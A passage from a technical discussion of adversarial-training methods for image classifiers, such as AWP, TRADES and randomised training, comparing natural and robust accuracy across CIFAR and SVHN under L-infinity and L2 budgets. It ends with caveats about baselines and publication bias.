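| Randomised training with AWP and TRADES | AWP with TRADES | PreAct ResNet-18 | PGD-20 | + / + | + / + | + / + |
| Randomised training with AWP and TRADES | Plain | PreAct ResNet-18 | PGD-20 | + / − | + / − | + / + |
| AWP with TRADES | Plain | PreAct ResNet-18 | PGD-20 | + / − | + / − | + / − |
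| RAAT | Plain | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | Not tested | + / + | + / + |
| RAAT++ | Plain | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | Not tested | − / − | − / − |

For randomised training under L-infinity, the PGD-20 results in the six-setting test come from the attacks crafted on another network.

The fourth and fifth rows combine results from two papers because Jin and colleagues didn't run plain adversarial training in all six settings. The baselines come from the later S2O paper, which has the same lead author and uses the same network and budgets. For plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, both papers report a natural accuracy of 82.41% and the same robust accuracies, so they probably share at least those runs.

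The comparison of AWP with plain adversarial training is the only one of the five methods and comparisons with results in all six settings that shows the AWP pattern. Neither of the two comparisons that cover only the CIFAR datasets shows it. The closest match elsewhere is Zhang, He and colleagues' repeat of the AWP experiment on CIFAR-10.

AWP with TRADES nearly reverses the pattern. Compared with plain adversarial training, its natural accuracy is 0.3 to 0.6 points higher under L-infinity and 1.2 to 1.8 points lower under L2, and the direction of each change is the same on SVHN as on the CIFAR datasets. TRADES may cause much of the drop in accuracy under L2, because its weight β was the same under both norms, and a value that suits the L-infinity attack could be too high for the milder L2 attack. The paper doesn't include TRADES without AWP under L2, which would be needed to test this.

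The choice of baseline can also determine whether a defence shows a gain or a loss in natural accuracy. Randomised training shows a gain in all six settings compared with AWP and TRADES. Compared with plain adversarial training, the same networks score 0.42 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 0.04 points lower on SVHN, both under L2. The SVHN difference is far too small to mean anything, but counting gains and losses gives it the same weight as a larger one.

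No other method in the table raises natural accuracy on SVHN while lowering it on CIFAR under the same norm. Among the methods tested only under L-infinity, HAT comes closest, but it helps on CIFAR-100 as well as on SVHN. If regularisation were generally harmful on photographs under the L-infinity budget, some other method should show a similar pattern.

This is only moderate evidence against a general effect of dataset and norm. The table isn't a survey of the field, the results in all six settings come from two research groups, and several rows share networks. Researchers also tend to tune and publish methods that improve both accuracies, so we should expect rows full of plus signs. A method that lost natural accuracy on photographs under L-infinity might never have been published, or its developers might have reduced its strength until the loss disappeared.
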